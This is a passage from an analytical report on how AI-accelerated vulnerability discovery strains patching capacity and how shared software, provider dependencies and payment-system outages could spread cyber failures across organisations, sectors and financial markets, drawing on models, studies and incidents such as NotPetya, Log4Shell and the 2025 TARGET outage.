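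Overload can also lead staff to repair the wrong flaws first. Faghani assumes that staff rank flaws less accurately when they have more findings than they can assess, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. Faster exploitation then gives attackers more time to use a flaw before it is repaired. If a repair takes 30 days and an exploit takes 20, attackers have 10 days to use it. If AI lets them write the exploit in five days, they have 25 days, even though the repair still takes 30.

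Faghani simulated 260 connected systems and allowed break-ins to spread between them. Doubling repair capacity cut the average backlog from 0.88 to 0.33 flaws per system. The inputs were invented, so these results illustrate how the model behaves and do not measure any real organisation.

The model may also overstate the danger of discovery, because it counts only known flaws towards an organisation's exposure. In the example with 30 new flaws and 50 repairs a month, the company has about 750 unrepaired flaws, known and hidden, when its backlog peaks. Without the speed-up it would have had about 900, nearly all hidden. If attackers can search the same software with similar AI models, hidden flaws are dangerous too, and the company is better off with the backlog. If attackers cannot find the flaws themselves, a large backlog is a new risk, because details may leak or a patch may reveal them.

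### When attackers speed up too

Cosandal and colleagues count hidden flaws as part of the danger. In their model, attackers may find a flaw before the defender does, and each active attacker attracts others, for instance by sharing a method. Attackers leave once they have used the flaw. Meanwhile, the defender has to discover the flaw, queue it for repair and patch it.

The number of attackers grows at the rate at which new ones join minus the rate at which existing ones leave. The defender's effective patching rate is the number of flaws it can patch in a given time minus the number of new ones that appear. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if attackers grow more slowly than both the defender's discovery rate and its effective patching rate. Cosandal and colleagues compare a baseline with a case in which AI doubles the abilities of both sides:

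| | Baseline | Both sides doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Defender's discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching rate | 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 2.00 − 0.80 = 1.20 |
| Average attacks per flaw | 34 | No finite limit |

Doubling both sides changes the balance between attacker and defender, because attacker growth is the difference between two rates and only one of them doubles. Attacker growth therefore more than triples and overtakes discovery. Effective patching improves sixfold for the same reason, but it only helps with flaws the defender has found.

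A few flaws stay hidden for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average has no finite limit, even though attackers do not use every flaw endlessly. This result assumes that attackers' interest keeps growing. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which interest fades with time, and there the average stays finite. The fading version seems more realistic, since attackers eventually run out of vulnerable machines or move on to newer flaws.

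Faghani warns about finding flaws without being able to repair them, while Cosandal and colleagues warn about repairing flaws quickly but finding too few. The two warnings are compatible. For a fixed defensive budget, Cosandal and colleagues recommend making the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. Microsoft's problem in late 2026 looks more like the one Faghani describes, at least for its customers. A small software company without access to a good model may still repair flaws quickly but find too few.

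### What a confirmed flaw costs

A model can produce a vulnerability report for a few dollars, but a person may need hours to check it. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost per confirmed flaw as the total cost of generating and checking all the reports, divided by the number that prove genuine.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws at $20 each, checking costs $200 each, and 10% are genuine. The total is $220,000 for 100 genuine flaws, or $2,200 per flaw. A model that is ten times cheaper reduces the cost per flaw by only $180, to $2,020. Halving the cost of checking saves $1,000 per flaw, and a model whose reports are genuine 20% of the time saves $1,100. Improving the evidence in each report therefore saves much more than using cheaper tokens.

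Real campaigns have had similar success rates. Mozilla received 112 reports of real bugs from Claude Opus 4.6 and accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, or about one in five. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking the reports would have cost between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Mozilla did not publish how long the checks took, so they assumed that an expert would spend between half an hour and two hours on each report.

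Writing, reviewing and releasing the patch takes still more work. A software company can budget for this, but in open source volunteers do much of it, often in the evenings and at weekends. Even a false report can take up a lot of time if it is plausible, because the maintainer has to figure out how the code works, find out which versions are affected, try to reproduce the problem and check whether a fix would break anything else.

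AI-generated reports and fake exploits are adding to the load. *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes* (Harper) reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, has accepted AI as a useful tool but tightened submission rules to prevent an unmanageable flood of AI reports. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake exploits are now common whenever a flaw gets a lot of attention. The most common reason VulnCheck's researchers, who collect public exploits, reject a submission is that it contains no exploit code.

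Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 published CVEs to the programme. Some findings may be false, duplicated or too minor for a CVE, and others may be unpublished until a patch is ready. Companies can also fix flaws without requesting a CVE. The gap is therefore only a rough guide to how much work remains, but its size suggests that confirming and repairing flaws takes much longer than finding them.

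Pesoli and colleagues want whoever runs the model to do more of this work. A company that depends on an open-source library would check the model's findings, write a test and a proposed patch, and only then contact the maintainers. They suggest measuring success by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. This seems fair, since the companies that benefit most from free software usually have more resources for the work than the volunteers do.

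### Automated repair

AI can also write patches. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for programs that find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the competing programs found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them.

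Since then, large software makers have built AI into their ordinary repair work. Mozilla connected Mythos to its existing tools for testing, removing duplicate reports, tracking bugs and checking patches. Its engineers valued the small test cases and proposed patches as well as the flaws it found. The 423 fixes in April suggest this arrangement can handle many flaws, although Mozilla has far more staff than most open-source projects.

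Reviewers still have to understand the patches. A security fix may change how a program treats unusual files, which may break another program that relies on the old behaviour. Reviewers can check one change like this by hand, but Pesoli and colleagues argue that a hundred of them create a "comprehension problem". They recommend that each automated patch come with an explanation of what was unsafe, what has changed and what might break.

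Software makers can also avoid many individual patches with a single design change. When Mozilla's engineers read the logs of their AI searches for flaws, they saw that the model had repeatedly tried one way of breaking out of the browser's restrictions and had failed because of an earlier design change.

Automated repair helps least with installing patches, because banks and substation operators face the same delays however quickly a model writes them. It will do more to relieve the shortage of programmers.

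### More flaws, but not yet more exploitation

If discovery has outrun repair, attackers should have more opportunities, but so far they have not made much use of them. VulnCheck identified 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, 15% more than the year before, and nearly 500 in the first half of 2026. Exploited flaws were therefore growing at a similar rate, while the catalogue of known flaws was growing much faster. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication hardly changed.

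Attackers seem no more likely to exploit flaws found by AI than other flaws. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. Only one of the 14 came from Project Glasswing. Patrick Garrity, who led the research, concluded that frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Rapid7's third-quarter figures are consistent with his conclusion. AI played an operational part in only 8% of the attack reports it followed, and humans still chose the targets in the documented cases.

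This is good evidence against the claim that a surge in discoveries leads directly to a surge in attacks. Most flaws are of little use to an attacker. Microsoft calculates that attackers have used only about 0.5% of the flaws published since 1999, and finds that they prefer those that give them control of a machine. If an organisation repairs the few dangerous flaws quickly, the size of its backlog is therefore a poor measure of its risk.

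The evidence is less reassuring about the future. VulnCheck's figures end in June, before Microsoft's surge began, and investigators often learn of an exploit long after its first use. Attackers have also relied mostly on weaker models until now. Flaws are being discovered faster than they are repaired, and defenders have been helped because attackers have not kept pace with discovery either. The PaperCut campaign suggests that this could change quickly for flaws that are already public.

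The change would probably be most damaging for machines that owners patch slowly and attackers already favour. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber security agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Of the flaws it added in 2026, 44% were in devices at the edge of a network or in tools for managing computers remotely, according to an executive at the software company Ivanti quoted by Krebs on Security. These systems are reachable from the internet and often have extensive control over the machines behind them. Network appliances can also take more than a year to patch.

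## How one flaw can disable many organisations and sectors

One flaw can cause many failures in two ways. Organisations may fail at the same time because they depend on the same software or provider, or a break-in may spread from one system to the next. The worst attacks have combined these two mechanisms, which need different defences.

### Simultaneous failure

If each of 100 firms has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, an average of one firm fails per year. That average is the same whether the firms have separate weaknesses or all rely on one component that has a 1% chance of failing. But only the shared component creates a realistic chance of all 100 firms failing at once.

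In a third, intermediate case, there is a 5% chance each year that somebody exploits a shared flaw, and the attack then has a 20% chance of succeeding against each firm.

| | Separate weaknesses | One shared component | Shared flaw that hits a fifth of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms lost a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without failures | 37% | 99% | 95% |
| Chance of losing ten or more firms | Under 1 in 10 million | 1% | 5% |
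| Chance of losing all 100 | Practically zero | 1% | Practically zero |

If the industry can withstand nine failures but not ten, the partly shared flaw is the most dangerous of the three, even though it never disables every organisation.

These fixed probabilities don't account for attackers choosing their targets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a shared provider becomes more valuable to attackers with each additional client, until they prefer it to the clients. For example, if breaking into the provider costs 50 times as much as breaking into one client, attacking the provider reaches more victims per dollar once it has over 50 clients. The paper's own numbers are only illustrative. A large provider can usually afford better security than its clients, but no single client has enough reason to pay for the protection that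 all of them need.

A flaw in shared software can also disrupt many organisations without a successful attack on each. In January 2020 the Dutch cyber security centre advised companies to switch off their Citrix systems, which many used for remote working, to prevent attackers from exploiting a flaw. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) cites this as a case where a vulnerability in widely used software affected society. Organisations that followed the advice lost the service whether or not anyone had attacked them.

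### The monoculture argument

When most computers run the same software, one flaw can disable many of them, just as one disease can destroy a crop of a single potato variety. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied this reasoning to Microsoft Windows, which then made up 94% of operating systems sold to American consumers. They argued that an attack threatens a whole society only if it hits something unique and indispensable or cascades from one machine to the next. A country can concentrate its defences around a few unique targets, but not around millions of ordinary computers whose owners know little about security.

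Backups protect against random faults but not against a cascade, because a second server with the same flaw is vulnerable to the same attack. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted several operating systems in wide use, and wanted governments to reduce Microsoft's dominance. A trade association that had long campaigned against that dominance published their report, but said the experts had reached their conclusions independently. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer lost his job at a security company after co-writing the report.

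According to Freedom to Tinker (2004), popular software suffers more infections because it attracts more attackers and because an infected machine finds new victims more easily. The second reason shows how much software diversity a country would need to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected computer tries ten others at random before its owner cleans it. If 94% of computers have the flaw, each infected computer infects about nine others. At 50% it infects five, and the outbreak still grows rapidly. Each computer infects fewer than one other only if the share is below 10%.

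Splitting the market between two systems would therefore halve the number of possible victims but would not stop the outbreak. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, makes a similar point about diversity in general. He had co-written the 2003 report, but by 2010 he thought its analysis had three flaws:

- Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and patches. The Storm worm infected 1–10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims.
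- Diversity is expensive. One system that experts have secured may be safer than two that less expert staff maintain.
- Two or three alternatives provide very little diversity, and an attacker can enter a mixed network through its weakest part.

Dave Aucsmith, who worked for Microsoft, had raised the objection about cost in a printed exchange with Geer, published as Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*. He pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft to save money, even though a design defect could then ground the whole fleet. This is a good argument for one airline, whose passengers can fly with another if its planes are grounded. It works less well for a whole industry, because each firm keeps its savings while everyone bears the systemic risk. If every airline flew the same aircraft, one defect could stop air travel.

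Schneier's point about the weakest part also depends on what the defender wants to protect. Suppose a bank runs its payments on two different systems, either of which can handle them alone, and each has an independent 1% chance of a break-in. The chance that somebody steals data from at least one system is about 2%, double the risk with one system. But the chance of losing both is 0.01%, so the bank is much more likely to keep its payments running. Systemic risk is mainly about keeping services running, so diversity is more valuable for reducing it than for protecting a firm against theft.

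Schneier's best objection is probably that computers differ from one another, and these differences still offer some protection. In the ConnectWise campaign of 2026, the attackers broke into only about 7% of the customers they tried. But AI could weaken this protection. The ESRB expects attackers to use models to tailor exploits to each target institution, which used to take skilled people a lot of time.

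Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommend running the same software everywhere but automatically varying each copy. Each copy might arrange its contents in memory differently, so that an exploit written for one fails on others. Microsoft announced such a defence for Windows in 2006. Automatic variation gives much of the benefit of diversity at little cost, but only against some flaws. It would not have stopped the attacks on Log4j, because they did not rely on a memory error, and it cannot stop a malicious update that every copy installs.

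Using AI to write several versions of the same program at low cost may not provide much diversity. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, wrote 48 versions of one program. Many of the versions failed in the same places. The paper adds that more capable models tend to make more similar errors. Defenders who all search for flaws with the same few models may therefore also miss the same flaws.

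### How a break-in spreads

The worm example has a threshold of one new infection per machine. Faghani derives a similar threshold for networks in which some systems have many more links than others. A link's strength measures how readily a break-in passes along it. Shared administrator passwords, for example, strengthen a link, and segmentation weakens it. A backlog of unrepaired flaws makes the receiving system more susceptible.

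Faghani uses these links to calculate a spread factor, *ρ*, which is roughly the rate at which existing break-ins cause new ones. (Mathematically, *ρ* is the spectral radius of the matrix of links.) The containment rate, *δ*, is the rate at which defenders isolate or clean compromised systems. When few systems are compromised, the outbreak grows if *ρ* is greater than *δ* and dies out if *ρ* is smaller.

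Consider a provider with 100 clients. Break-ins can pass along each link in either direction with a strength of 0.05 a day, and every system is fully susceptible. The provider can infect 100 clients, and each client can infect the provider in return, so a round trip has a strength of 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. A round trip takes two steps, so the spread factor is the square root:

*ρ* = 0.05 × √100 = 0.5

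With a containment rate of 0.4 a day, a compromised system stays infectious for two and a half days on average. The outbreak grows because the spread factor of 0.5 exceeds the containment rate. Segmentation that weakens every link by 60% reduces the link strength to 0.02 and the spread factor to 0.2, so the outbreak dies out. Defenders could also stop it by containing each break-in in under two days on average. With the original link strength, the outbreak would also die out if the provider had fewer than 64 clients.

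An outbreak below the threshold can still do a lot of damage. If the provider can infect its clients but they cannot infect it, the spread factor is zero and the outbreak cannot sustain itself. The provider would still infect about 11 of its 100 clients before defenders contained the outbreak, or about 5 with segmentation. Many real suppliers are closer to this one-way case, so segmentation may limit the damage without being what prevents a cascade.

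Faghani writes in the abstract that, in networks with a few heavily connected hubs, segmentation can reduce the spread of break-ins more than faster repair does. In the simulation of such a network, however, faster repair worked better. Doubling repair capacity produced a risk score of 0.66, compared with 0.83 for cutting link strength by 60%. Doing both worked best, with a score of 0.62.

The formula suggests that this is because doubling repair shrinks the backlog, which lowers each system's susceptibility from about 0.38 to 0.17. This weakens the spread by 57%, almost as much as segmentation does, and also prevents some of the initial break-ins. But nobody has calibrated the model on a real network, so a bank cannot use it to choose which defence to buy.

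### Three tests from experience

NotPetya, a destructive program released in June 2017, compromised organisations simultaneously and then spread through their networks. Attackers hid it in an update for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* describes as widely used in Ukraine. From the machines that received the update, NotPetya moved by itself to other Windows machines on the same networks, partly through a flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. It also stole passwords, which let it reach machines that had the patch.

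NotPetya spread into the networks of multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The New York Fed's *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) describes this spread beyond the original target as inadvertent. Some companies halted operations for weeks, according to MLex's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused 15 billion loss to customers*. The shipping company Maersk could restore its networks because a power cut happened to have taken its Ghana office offline, which preserved the data there. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days.

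Most of the economic damage fell on companies that NotPetya never infected. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that disruption to the infected firms' customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. MLex reports a conservative estimate of $15 billion in lost profits for these customers, but the fourfold ratio is the safer figure because it appears in the published study. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

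Gofman (2020), in a discussion of *Pirates without Borders*, distinguished three channels through which a cyberattack can spread between firms. In the IT channel, the attack itself reaches the computers of suppliers and customers. In the sales channel, an infected firm produces less and buys less. In the liquidity channel, the infected firm gives its customers less time to pay and asks its own suppliers for more. A customer can block the IT channel by segmenting its network, but this does not help when goods do not arrive, and spare stock, other suppliers and cash are then more useful.

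Crosignani and colleagues found that many customers of the suppliers hit in 2017 coped partly by borrowing from banks, mainly through existing credit lines. An attack that disabled banks at the same time as suppliers would cut customers off from that credit when they needed it.

Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the Log4j library, affected far more products than the M.E.Doc compromise, yet it did not disable many organisations at once. Programs used the library in different ways, so attackers often had to adapt their methods to each product. A successful exploit also only gave them access, and many used it to steal computing power or information, which they could do without stopping the victim's operations. Defenders rushed to patch or disconnect exposed systems, and the official US review found no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw.

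Thousands of organisations had to begin repairs for Log4Shell in the same weeks, each searching its systems for the same library. According to the review, vulnerable copies were likely to remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer. Recovery was therefore much slower than from NotPetya, but most organisations could keep operating in the meantime.

In October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business showed that a provider can fail without an attacker. Amazon traced it to a fault in the automatic system that maintains network addresses for one of its databases in Virginia. The system left an address blank, so other programs could no longer find the database. Amazon restored the address in about three hours, but other Amazon services that relied on the database had fallen behind or failed, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage disrupted social media, payment apps and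 some British banks and government services. Most of Amazon's other regions kept working because they run separately, which limited the damage.

| Case | What spread | What limited it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | A malicious update, then automatic infection, then missing supplies | Disconnected networks, surviving backups, alternative suppliers and credit | Days to weeks |
| Log4Shell | Exposure to the same flaw, and the work of repairing it | Differences between products, and rapid patching | Years, mostly without loss of service |
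| Amazon outage | A fault in one service, then failures in services that relied on it | Separation between regions | About 15 hours |

These cases suggest that a system that controls many machines is more dangerous than code that many products share. M.E.Doc's update system, Amazon's address system and the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 could each change many machines at once. Log4j's maintainers had no such power over the products that contained their library, and attackers had to exploit those products separately.

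A flaw that AI finds in a common library is therefore most likely to cause many scattered break-ins and a lot of repair work. It is much more dangerous if it lets attackers into an update system, a cloud provider's controls or a tool for managing computers remotely. Automated attacks could make the scattered break-ins more dangerous too, by exploiting the flaw in thousands of separate products within hours. The ARTEX campaigns are an early sign of this, although their success rates were low.

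### How sectors depend on each other

A disruption to one sector can stop another even if the two share no software. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, include this in a framework of five ways in which frontier AI changes the risks to critical infrastructure:

- Capability emergence: AI gives attackers and defenders new abilities.
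- Infiltration pathways: attackers get in through data, models and suppliers.
- Cross-system propagation: failures pass between systems that depend on each other.
- Control authority: people lose effective control over automated decisions.
- Response capacity: organisations may be unable to detect, contain and recover from failures.

Thapa and colleagues focus mostly on AI that infrastructure operators install themselves, so only part of the framework applies to flaws in ordinary software. They classified 157 sources under capability emergence but only 23 under cross-system propagation, and they call the evidence on propagation sparse. Spread between sectors is therefore the least researched part of the argument, though these counts don't measure how often such failures happen.

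Thapa and colleagues build on older infrastructure research that separates four kinds of dependence between systems. Dependence is physical when one system needs another's output, cyber when it needs another's information, geographic when both are in the same place, and logical when they affect each other in some other way, such as through prices. Electricity, telecoms, cloud services and payments depend on each other mainly in physical and cyber ways.

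| Sector | Needs electricity for | Needs telecoms for | Needs cloud services for | Needs payments for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Restarting power stations after a blackout | Monitoring and controlling remote equipment | Some planning and customer systems | Buying fuel and settling trades |
| Telecoms | Phone masts and exchanges | – | Some customer and network management systems | Collecting bills and paying suppliers |
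| Cloud services | Computers and cooling | Connecting data centres to customers | – | Collecting bills and paying suppliers |
| Payments | Card terminals and data centres | Carrying messages between shops and banks | Some banking apps and fraud checks | – |

These dependencies become urgent at very different speeds. Card terminals stop almost immediately without power or a connection, so a blackout stops many payments within minutes. Phone masts often have batteries for a few hours, and large data centres have generators that can run for days if fuel arrives. An electricity company can usually wait several days for a payment, so a short failure in finance is unlikely to cause a blackout.

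The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal followed this pattern, although no cyberattack caused it. Many shops could take only cash, and mobile service got worse over the afternoon as batteries ran down. Most customers had power again by the next morning.

A telecoms failure can stop payments even when the power stays on. In July 2022, a faulty network update at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, cut off more than 12 million customers. It also stopped Interac, the national debit payment network, which relied on Rogers for its connections. Many shops and banks used other telecoms companies but still could not take debit payments. Service returned for most customers within about a day, and Interac announced that it would add another telecoms supplier.

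Dependencies like Interac's are easy to miss until something fails. An essay in ACM Queue argues that so many services share the internet that society's total dependence on it cannot be estimated, and that people therefore underestimate that dependence. Adrian and colleagues similarly find that supervisors have few standard measures of critical dependencies and may not know how quickly a disruption could spread. A firm with two suppliers may think it has a backup when both rely on the same cloud region or cable.

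Mutual dependence also slows recovery. Rogers' engineers struggled to reach their equipment and each other because they relied on the failed network. Grid operators likewise need communications to restore power across a region, and telecoms companies need power to run their networks. Batteries and generators normally give one sector enough time to recover while the other still works. If attackers disabled both on the same day, engineers in each sector would have to wait for the other while the batteries ran down.

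## How exposed financial markets are

A fault in financial software usually takes hours or days to do serious harm, because firms hold spare cash and can borrow more. The danger is greatest when an outage outlasts this cash and credit or disables the systems firms need to use them.

### How an outage could become a crisis

Banks pay each other with reserves, the money they hold at the central bank, and they rely on incoming payments to fund many of their outgoing ones. For example, a medium-sized bank might start the day with $4 billion in reserves, expect $6 billion from one large bank and $5 billion from others, and owe $12 billion. On a normal day it would end with $3 billion.

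If an attack stops the large bank from sending payments, the medium-sized bank is $3 billion short instead and has to borrow the money or delay some of its own payments. The large bank's account keeps filling up with money it cannot use, because the central bank can credit the account even while the large bank's own computers are down. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, call such a bank a "liquidity black hole", where liquidity is the cash a firm has available to pay what it owes.

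A bank that doesn't know when its missing $6 billion will arrive, or which other banks have the same problem, can protect itself by delaying its own payments, but this leaves the next bank short as well.

The shortage reaches markets when firms cannot meet margin calls, which are demands for cash or other assets as security against losses on a trade. A fund still waiting for a payment may have to sell bonds to raise the cash. If many funds do this at once, prices fall and cause further margin calls. At first the firms may lack cash but still own more than they owe. They become insolvent if they lose enough on these sales, or if an attack damages records so badly that nobody can tell who owes what.

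Customers may lose confidence before any of this happens, because from outside, a bank with broken software looks much like a bank that has run out of money. The IMF's 2024 work on cyber risk found no significant "cyber runs" up to then, but found modest and fairly persistent withdrawals from smaller American banks after attacks. An attack can also slow a run because, as Eisenbach and colleagues point out, customers gain less by withdrawing first if the bank cannot pay anyone. But they may then withdraw money from the parts of the bank that still work, or from other banks they suspect of having the same problem.

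A lender can interrupt this chain early by supplying the missing $3 billion. An outage is therefore likely to cause a crisis only if it lasts a long time or also stops the lending.

### The points that are hard to replace

The ECB counts substitutability, or how easily something else can replace a failed service, among the key factors that determine whether a cyber incident threatens financial stability. A customer whose banking app fails can often pay with another bank's card, but banks have no such alternative when the system that connects them fails.

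The main systems for large payments are Fedwire for dollars, T2 for euros and CHAPS for pounds. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day in 2018. T2S, a sister system of T2, settles securities trades by exchanging the securities for cash. PostTrade 360's *T2 and T2S outage made for scare over FMI resilience* puts T2S's ordinary volume at about €800 billion a day. Under international standards, such systems should be able to resume operating within two hours of a disruption.

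Clearing houses are also hard to replace. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract, so neither loses out if the other defaults. It also calculates how much collateral each firm has to provide. If its software failed, firms might not know what they owed. They could not quickly move thousands of open contracts to another clearing house, and for some contracts there are hardly any others.

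Other systems, such as CHIPS for large dollar payments and CLS for currency trades, reduce the cash that banks need by offsetting what they owe each other. If one bank owes another $100 million and the other owes it $95 million, they can settle both debts with one payment of $5 million. Without offsetting, they would have to send $195 million in total. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, if such a service failed and banks sent the payments through Fedwire instead, they would have to process extra payments worth about three times their daily reserves.

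Some technology suppliers are nearly as hard to replace. Kotidis and Schreft (2023) explain in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* that changing supplier is expensive, partly because competing products often don't work together. Banks therefore tend to stay with their supplier, which gives it less reason to compete on security.

### A simulated attack on a large bank

Eisenbach and colleagues used records of Fedwire payments from 2018 to estimate how far a shortage would spread. For each day of the year, they removed all the payments sent by one of the five most active banks, left every other payment unchanged, and recalculated the reserves each bank would have had that evening. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days.

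On average, 6% of the other banks became impaired. These were mostly large banks, so they held about 38% of bank assets. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), estimates the average impairment at 31% of the network. The five most active banks sent almost half of all payments by value, so a problem at one of them mainly affects the others.

A bank counts as impaired if it ends the day with reserves more than two standard deviations below their usual level. If a bank usually has $10 billion and the standard deviation is $1 billion, it would count as impaired with $7.9 billion. The 38% therefore measures how many banks would have unusually little cash, and many of them could still pay everything they owed.

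The simulation also assumes that the attacked bank sends no payments all day and that nobody lends to the other banks, which makes the result too pessimistic for a one-day outage. But the result is too optimistic for a longer outage. When Eisenbach and colleagues extended the attack to five days, the average shortage across all banks rose about eightfold, from $122 billion to $1 trillion.

In another version, banks protect themselves by withholding payments. This increases the number of impaired banks only slightly, but the withheld payments can total more than 2.5 times America's daily economic output. A bank can therefore count as unimpaired by the study's main measure while its customers wait for their money.

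If the payments never arrived, for instance because an attack had permanently destroyed the records, the shortage would become a loss. For the worst-affected 5% of impaired banks, the loss would equal 37% or more of their tier-1 capital, a bank's main buffer against losses. Recovering accurate records therefore matters even more than recovering quickly.

An attacker could do more damage by choosing the day. Attacking on days when the target sends especially large payments increases the effect by about 25%, and attacking on the worst day of the year increases it by about 63%. Identifying the worst day requires knowledge of the whole payment network that an attacker is unlikely to have.

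### A real attack on a supplier

Kotidis and Schreft studied an attack that took a major American technology supplier offline for several days. They do not disclose the supplier's name or the dates. When the supplier discovered the attack, it shut down its systems to limit the damage, and some banks lost their usual way of sending payments through Fedwire. The study compares these banks with others that did not depend on the supplier for payments.

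On the first and worst day, the supplier's customers sent 33% fewer payments than the comparison group, and 46% less by value. Yet the attack disrupted only 0.32% of all Fedwire payments that day. The largest banks, which account for most of the traffic, usually connect to Fedwire directly and could carry on.

The customers also switched to slower, more manual ways of sending payments. If none had, the disrupted share would have been 0.7%, more than twice as high. The switch did not go smoothly, partly because staff needed advance authorisation and had to prove their identity. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, and banks used the extra time to send some of their largest payments.

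Banks with no connection to the supplier were affected too, because money they expected did not arrive. Smaller ones tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve, larger ones from other banks, and the very largest used their reserves. These banks also sent more payments in the evening, which prevented a significant shortage at a third group of banks. Kotidis and Schreft (2025) add that large banks coped better with the attack.

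In the simulation, by contrast, an attack on a supplier with several large and medium-sized clients impairs banks that hold 60% of assets. The two results measure different things, and the simulated clients could not send any payments. Even so, the real attack is good evidence that simulations without fallback plans exaggerate the effect of a short outage. It is weaker evidence about an attack on a supplier to the five largest banks, or one that also stopped Fedwire from taking payments by the slower routes.

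*Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability*, Blueprint's reprint of an IMF article, estimates that extreme losses from a cyber incident at a single company have more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. The largest American banks earn that much in a few weeks, but losing it would bankrupt many small ones. The figure is a poor guide to systemic risk, because an outage at a payment system could cost its operator very little and still leave thousands of firms without cash.

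### Four failures that the system absorbed

The most serious recent test of a central payment system was an accidental hardware failure. On 27 February 2025, a storage component failed at the data centre running T2 and T2S, and the mechanism meant to take over from it failed too. According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*, T2 was down for about ten hours and T2S for about eight. The component's manufacturer had never seen such a double failure.

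Most of the delay came from a mistaken diagnosis. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that staff at first blamed an error in the database that the two systems shared. Switching to the backup site would have copied such an error there, so they searched the transactions for it instead. They identified the broken hardware only in the afternoon, began the switch shortly before 4pm and resumed settlement at 6pm.

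During the outage, banks could submit critical payments by hand through an emergency channel. A few dozen went through, compared with hundreds of thousands on a normal day. More than 15,000 mostly elderly and poor people in Greece received their welfare payments late, and many people in Austria received their salaries and pensions late. The next day was the end of the month, when many more people were due to be paid. If the outage had lasted until then, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that had not arrived.

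Staff cleared most of the waiting payments overnight. Many securities trades still failed to settle on time, but supervisors did not expect firms to pay the usual penalties, as A&O Shearman's *ESMA statement on treatment of settlement fails* (2025) explains.

Britain had a shorter failure on 14 August 2023, when a technical fault stopped CHAPS for several hours. CHAPS carries payments for house purchases as well as payments between banks, so some buyers had to wait for their keys. The Bank of England extended the system's opening hours that day to process the delayed payments.

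The two attacks of 2023 hit private firms. In January, criminals used ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, against ION, a company whose software processes brokers' trades in futures and similar contracts. According to Kotidis and Schreft, the attack forced several American and European banks and brokers to process trades by hand. One broker, StoneX, could not run its payment checks, which delayed its clearing services. The American regulator also had to postpone its weekly report on traders' positions for several weeks.

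In November 2023, ransomware hit a New York subsidiary of the Chinese bank ICBC that settled trades in US government bonds. According to press reports, the attackers got in through a known flaw in a Citrix device, for which a patch had been available for about a month. The subsidiary disconnected its systems and sent settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. It temporarily owed about $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that handled its settlement, and its parent company had to supply money. Other firms sent their trades elsewhere.

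| Incident | Cause | What kept the damage limited |
|---|---|---|
| TARGET (T2 and T2S), 2025 | Hardware fault | A working backup site, late opening, and luck with the date |
| CHAPS, 2023 | Technical fault | Repair within hours and late opening |
| ION, 2023 | Ransomware | Manual processing, with exchanges and clearing houses still working |
| ICBC's US unit, 2023 | Ransomware | Credit from another bank, money from the parent, and other brokers |

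The ICBC case is closest to the danger that AI poses, because an ordinary delay in patching apparently let criminals disrupt trades in the world's most important bond market. But ICBC's subsidiary was only one of many firms in that market. If the same flaw had let attackers into BNY Mellon and the competing brokers that week, far fewer firms could have handled the trades.

An attack on a central system could disrupt it for longer than an accident. The TARGET outage, caused by a broken component, lasted ten hours, and staff hesitated for hours because they were unsure whether the backup would inherit the fault. After an attack, they would have to establish that nobody had altered the data or broken into the backup as well. An attacker could try to make this difficult, and the outage might then last several days.

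### How much protection the buffers give

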